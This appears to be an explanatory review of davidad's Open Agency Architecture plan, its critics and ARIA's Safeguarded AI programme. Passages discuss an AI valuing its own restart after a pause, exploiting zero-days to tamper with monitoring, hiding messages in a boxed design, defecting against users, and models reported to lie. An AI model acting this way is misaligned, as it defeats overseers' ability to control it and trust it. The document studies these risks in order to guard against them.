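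Kolly and Segerie were encouraged by progress in verifying neural networks. They write that the best methods could handle networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Davidad gave the example of VGG16, an image-recognition network. Entrants in a competition for verification tools had proved that certain small changes to an image can't change the network's answer, which is a form of adversarial robustness.

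The number of neurons is a poor measure of how close this is to OAA, because a robustness proof usually covers one decision about images very similar to a given one. An OAA certificate would have to cover a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation the policy faces next. Kolly and Segerie noted that model checking for RL agents was still limited to simple environments, and they were unsure whether it could scale up within a few years.

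The number of situations is a large part of the problem. A robot's position can take infinitely many values, so a checker has to group them into a finite number of cells and prove a limit that holds throughout each cell. With ten divisions per variable, three variables give 1,000 cells and 20 variables give 10²⁰. Using larger cells makes checking faster but the limits looser. Davidad thought a checker could always produce correct limits in finite time, though they might not be tight enough to be useful.

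He did not expect existing methods to scale well. He wanted capable AI to guide the search for a proof, and thought this would depend on a good framework for building the world model, which he considered the hard part. The 2026 formalisation results support the use of AI in proof search, since they show AI producing enormous proofs that a computer can check. But mathematicians had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification. By contrast, nobody would know in advance that a given policy was safe, and if it wasn't, no search would produce a valid certificate.

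A commenter on the post tested the hypothesis on ordinary computers, using the example of a screen that must reliably show which program a machine is running. An AI might tamper with it through a zero-day, a software flaw that the defenders don't know about. The commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw, or whether developers would have to verify all the hardware and software. Either requirement could easily make the project cost more than the Large Hadron Collider.

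The reply was that training could penalise any action unless the world model could rule out, with high confidence, that it would exploit a flaw in the computer. Developers would then need to show only that each action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw, without proving that the computer has none. The commenter agreed that this seemed easier, but doubted that anyone would soon achieve even this for an AI doing useful work.

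The limit on the risk from each action would have to be very strict. If an AI takes a million actions and each has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is at most one in a thousand. With a limit of one in a million per action, the same calculation gives no useful guarantee. The AI could reduce the risk by using the computer only in familiar ways, but this would make it less able to write new software.

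A sceptical reviewer on LessWrong thought the commenter's objection was sound, and understood that davidad would require formal verification of everything on the computer. The reviewer also proposed a more practical test, which was to build and run a provably safe robot factory. The reviewer thought this seemed like a minimum for useful AI, but quite implausible with the methods in the post. The reviewer asked for similar explanations of how the plan would handle household robots, software that people run and physical objects designed by an AI.

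The factory is a good test because it involves all of the first three hypotheses. Developers would have to model the machinery, define harm to workers and customers, and prove something about a policy that controls the machinery and limits the harm. Davidad's solar-panel robots partly answer this, since they would also do physical work near people. But a factory that makes robots also affects people far outside it, and a certificate for the factory floor would not cover what buyers do with the robots.

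### Time-bounded optimisation

The fourth hypothesis is that developers can train agents to pursue a goal for a limited time and then stop. Davidad was "pretty confident" that time limits could make high-performing agents avoid lock-in, meaning changes that people can't later reverse.

The method requires each period to be fully separate from the next. Davidad specified that a pause must stop training signals from passing from the agent that continues afterwards back to the agent deciding whether to pause. Otherwise the earlier agent could learn to value what happens after the pause, and might try to influence whether people restart it.

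Collman asked whether a time limit also removes any guarantee about what happens after it. Suppose an agent stops after a week, as required, but has stored a chemical in a tank that starts to leak in the second week. If the desiderata cover only the first week, the certificate is still valid. Developers could make the desiderata cover a longer period than the reward does, but the world model would then have to predict further ahead, with more uncertainty.

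The post's case for the hypothesis is theoretical. Kolly and Segerie cite no trained agent that stops as intended, and they list experiments with time-bounded RL as a project for researchers. Ordinary RL training often uses episodes of fixed length, but this is weak evidence because the training program ends the episode and the agent never has to choose to stop.

Kolly and Segerie also doubted whether RL was capable enough for the plan. They gave the example of MuZero, which could not play games like Stratego well. In Stratego, players can't see the ranks of their opponent's 40 pieces, so they have to act on incomplete information, as an AI in the real world would. Kolly and Segerie thought language models might have to help start the training, but did not know how to combine those models' abilities with the easier verification they expected from RL.

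Stratego is no longer a good reason for this doubt. DeepMind had already published DeepNash, an RL program that played at human expert level, in December 2022. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota and colleagues (2025) trained a system that played far better than the best humans, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Both systems trained in a fast, exact simulation of the game. An agent in OAA would have to learn from a slower and less certain world model, and its developers would then have to prove that what it learned was safe.

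## The authors' overall verdict and what became of the plan

Kolly and Segerie thought the plan could fail even if all four hypotheses were true, because it would be expensive, slow and politically difficult. They still thought it was worth pursuing.

### Criticisms of the strategy

They first criticized the plan's high alignment tax, the extra cost and delay of building an AI this way. They thought the major AI companies would have to agree to stop training larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. A company that stopped alone would fall behind the others.

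The timing makes an agreement harder. Developers need language models close to AGI to write the world model, so they can't do most of the work early. If AGI arrives sooner than expected, or one major company refuses to wait, the plan could quickly fail. A commenter on the post guessed that the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6. Another found the technical problems daunting but was more sceptical about coordination, which they considered the key problem for any proposal to keep a powerful AI in a box.

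Kolly and Segerie also worried that the plan has many parts that all have to work, and that it uses a political bargain in place of outer alignment. Someone has to decide whether the stakeholders are countries, religions, companies or generations, including people not yet born, and how much weight each gets.

These decisions can change the result. Suppose two blocs use Nash bargaining to divide a benefit, and the first bloc's share is *x*. The solver maximises *x*(1 − *x*), so each bloc gets half. If the first bloc counts as two stakeholders with identical interests, the solver maximises *x*²(1 − *x*) instead, and the first bloc gets two thirds.

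Davidad accepted in the annex that the plan would need a substantive answer about who gets bargaining power, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. Kolly and Segerie hoped that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that red-teaming would catch harmful desiderata, but they were unsure how robust this would be.

### Reasons for hope

Kolly and Segerie pointed out that people have already completed projects as complex as Google Maps and the Large Hadron Collider. Some Airbus models have never had a severe accident, and neither have the more than 50 nuclear plants run by the French company EDF. These examples are encouraging about large projects in general, but less so about getting a new technology right the first time, because aircraft and reactor designers could learn from decades of earlier accidents.

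They agreed that the plan was impossible in 2023. They hoped that almost-general AI systems that were not yet too dangerous would later help people build the world model. Even if the plan failed, they expected it to improve scientists' understanding of world models and human desires, which could help other research. They also thought the plan would make particularly good use of academic researchers.

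The diplomatic benefits might come early too. An international coalition would improve coordination on AI, and Kolly and Segerie thought it would be easier to pitch than a slowdown. It would address deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Davidad argued that decision-makers would be more willing to join if they knew how the coalition would govern the resulting AI, provided they believed that even the winner of a race faced a real risk of catastrophe. He expected different AI companies to be good at different parts of the plan, so the project could look more like the Apollo programme than the Manhattan Project.

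### The comparison with OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's plan at the time was to build AI systems that could do alignment research and let them look for a solution. Kolly and Segerie called this a meta-level plan because it leaves the actual planning to AI, whereas davidad had said what to build. They noted that OpenAI's automated researchers might come up with something like OAA. They also thought that if davidad's plan failed, it at least wouldn't destroy the world through an AI race.

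Even so, they wrote that OpenAI's plan "may still be more realistic". They thought that building the world model would take a more capable AI than publishing papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They treated the ability to publish there as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. If so, AI would be able to start improving itself before it could write the world model, and the world would need strong coordination to prevent a runaway process. AI that helps with alignment research seemed to them much easier to build.

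The order they predicted seems partly right. In a January 2026 dialogue with an interviewer called Vals, published as *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad wrote that recursive self-improvement had been under way for training data since 2024 and was beginning for algorithms. Nobody yet has a world model like the one OAA needs.

But a single threshold now looks too simple. davidad says self-improvement began gradually, and later in 2026 AI agents formalised some of the longest proofs in mathematics. So an AI that can write large formal documents may not need to be far more capable than one that is starting to improve itself.

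### The verdict and its reception

Kolly and Segerie concluded that the plan was "crazy", but that the problem was also "crazy hard". They preferred an unorthodox strategy to none, and thought the plan could produce useful research on automatic formalisation, model verification and infra-Bayesian simulation.

They quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment. Soares doubted that the technical hopes would work out, but credited davidad with having a plan that might be feasible if they did. In a comment under the post, he added that he was enthusiastic about testing one narrow technical part but not particularly compelled by the rest, partly because he hadn't looked at it closely.

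Siméon Campos was more committed. He had spent over 20 hours with davidad in two months and planned to put his own time and resources into the proposal. He gave it a 10–20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to scaled-up language models within a couple of years.

By February 2026, according to LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture*, the explainer had 167 points from readers' votes and 40 comments, while davidad's original draft had 80 points. The explainer also came 23rd in LessWrong's yearly vote on which posts have held up best, according to *Voting results for the 2023 Review* (2025). These figures suggest that many readers found the explanation valuable, but not necessarily that they supported the plan.

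Later proposals include the AI Objectives Institute's prototype roadmap and the Gaia Network (December 2023), which was meant to reach OAA in practical, incremental steps. Segerie wrote that the plan also inspired constructability, an approach that relies on traditional software engineering instead of formal verification.

### The roadmap and Segerie's review

The post's annex includes an ambitious four-stage roadmap. Segerie reviewed the post in the winter of 2024–25 and assessed the roadmap's progress. By then, davidad was running Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

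| Stage | Planned date | Segerie's assessment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research and small experiments | Third quarter of 2023 | Mostly not done, though ARIA had hired many mathematicians to work on the theory | Theory further along; first useful tools expected at the end of 2027 |
| 2. First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | No longer meaningful because of ARIA | ARIA is building an open-source toolkit that companies could use |
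| 3. Joint commitment by AI companies to invest more in OAA | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | "Almost here" | No known commitment |
| 4. International consortium to build OAA | By 2029, with planning from 2024 | Coordination harder than he had thought | Davidad no longer thinks the necessary coordination is feasible |

Segerie thought davidad had done much better than expected at building coalitions and raising money, with $74 million over four years. He counted stage 3 as nearly complete because of this funding and a manifesto with several well-known authors. That seems generous, since "the critical thing" in the roadmap was a formal arrangement among AI companies, not a government grant.

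He was less happy with the technical work. He thought only one of the four early projects, training language models to write formal models, was more or less solved, and he expected AI progress to finish it by default. Nobody had produced the planned heuristics for the solver or a public prototype. He did not recommend more "safe by design" research to policymakers, mainly because there were no prototypes. The sceptical reviewer also wanted prototypes early, but expected them to fail.

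Segerie still thought this was the only plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period, and do so in a somewhat ethical and democratic way, but he wrote that it was "probably not going to happen in time". He remained excited about it and hoped davidad would spend the next year seeing what could already be done with models such as OpenAI's o3.

### The infra-Bayesian Super Mario

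The prototype Segerie most wanted was the "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" from the roadmap. He argued that if it was simple, someone should have built it by then, and if it wasn't, people ought to know. The same proposal had baffled both Kosoy and her former student.

Someone replied to the student, guessing that it meant running the whole Safeguarded AI process inside a video game, but noted that ARIA seemed to be skipping games and going straight to physical systems. A later update cited a new ARIA funding call for small, self-contained prototypes in increasingly advanced environments, such as Atari games. The call makes a game prototype a reasonable idea, but doesn't explain what would be infra-Bayesian about it.

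One simple possibility is a game with some unknown probabilities. Suppose Mario could take a high route, where a platform collapses with a probability between 5% and 30%, or a low route, where an enemy catches him 20% of the time. An agent that assumed the midpoint, 17.5%, would take the high route, but one that judged each route by its worst case would take the low route, because a 20% risk is better than a 30% risk. Such a game would need only the simpler core of the theory, and someone who had studied the whole theory might reasonably expect something with that name to use more of it.

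### From OAA to Safeguarded AI

A commenter wrote that the explainer had been one of their first introductions to davidad's agenda and had led them to work on initiatives like the manifesto, which was probably *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024). That paper, whose authors included davidad, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

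There is no similar evidence that the post influenced ARIA's decision to fund the programme. Davidad had devised the plan before the post appeared, and he brought the ideas to ARIA himself. The reading list in the programme's 2026 thesis includes the manifesto but not the post.

In the updated version of *Safeguarded AI* from May 2026, Ammann writes that the original programme thesis, from early 2024, had two aims. The first was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. The second was to use that result to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks those guarantees.

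The programme kept OAA's formal world models, specifications, proof certificates, version control and use of category theory. It also kept uncertainty without probabilities and the study of how stakeholders could bargain over acceptable risks. But it planned separate products for areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, rather than one top-level AI for a pivotal process. Each product needs a model of only part of the world, which makes the first hypothesis much easier to satisfy.

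ARIA gave the programme £59 million. Its *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory projects, including Kosoy's, which has closed, and Sam Staton's on probability and category theory, which is still active. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software. Nine more teams were to work on mathematical and computational methods for safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

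ARIA had also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning, but in 2025 it cancelled this and redirected the money to the toolkit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without special funding. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough.

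ARIA later dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

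This is a large change from OAA. A proof that software is secure can be valid whether or not the AI that wrote it is trustworthy, and producing it doesn't require a model of the whole world. But the proof depends on its assumptions about what an attacker can do. ARIA therefore requires teams to state these assumptions clearly, and a separate team will try to break each verified system.

### Davidad's later views

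Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over from davidad as director in 2026. He is now a technical adviser to the programme. According to the Center for Humane Technology, he started his own alignment initiative in April 2026.

In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, davidad said that in 2022 he had expected OAA to take five to ten years. He still thought the approach was technically feasible, but now believed it would come too late to prevent the deployment of a dangerous superintelligence. He had also given up on the plan's political premise, that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI safely. He blamed this largely on a reported Chinese project to end the country's dependence on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines. Even if the project fails, he argued, it is credible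 enough to make a joint slowdown unattractive. He still thought the US and China could agree to keep the most capable models from the general public.

His account of the world model had moved away from the explainer's comparison with video games. He said the model would supply scientific assumptions for proofs, for example that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, and that thinking of it as a simulator was a common misunderstanding. A superintelligent AI locked in a secure container could then solve problems stated in the model's language, such as designing a protective mask with a given cost and weight.

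To stop the AI from hiding a message in the design, people would add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, until only one answer was best. The AI would have to prove that it had found that answer. Davidad estimated that tasks people could specify this way generate 5–12% of GDP. This is a lot of useful work, but the alignment tax would still be high, because developers would have to give up most other uses of the AI.

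He no longer doubts that language models can be aligned. In his January 2026 dialogue with Vals, he wrote that AI development was probably "in the right basin", meaning that AI systems that reflect on and improve themselves would tend to become good. He still saw a 5–8% risk, which he called unacceptable. He also still objected to training models on quick human judgements, as RLHF often does, and preferred that a capable AI give the rewards under a written constitution.

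Part of his evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also began doing things like praising Hitler. Davidad infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training them in one virtue should strengthen others. The research suggests that different kinds of bad behaviour are connected, but not that ordinary training will make a model reliably good. He also relies on his own conversations with each new model, and acknowledges that he can't pass this evidence on to others. Vals objected that many people reported regular lies from Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models davidad considered closest to being aligned.

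Davidad expects some AI systems to be dangerous and hopes the good ones will form a coalition against them. The tools from Safeguarded AI would let the coalition's members prove things to each other. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution, worried that AI agents might soon do months of work at a time with perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of actively working against their user. Davidad agreed that this was plausible, but replied that if 20 AIs worked together and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting per day, a majority would never defect.

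If the failures are independent, the chance that at least 11 of the 20 defect on a given day is about 2 in 10²⁸. But if all 20 share a flaw that the same situation triggers, the chance could still be one in a thousand. Labenz raised this possibility, and davidad answered that different system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour) would probably make the AIs diverse enough. He thought different weights would help as well. Different weights seem safer, since copies of one model can share a flaw from training whatever their instructions.
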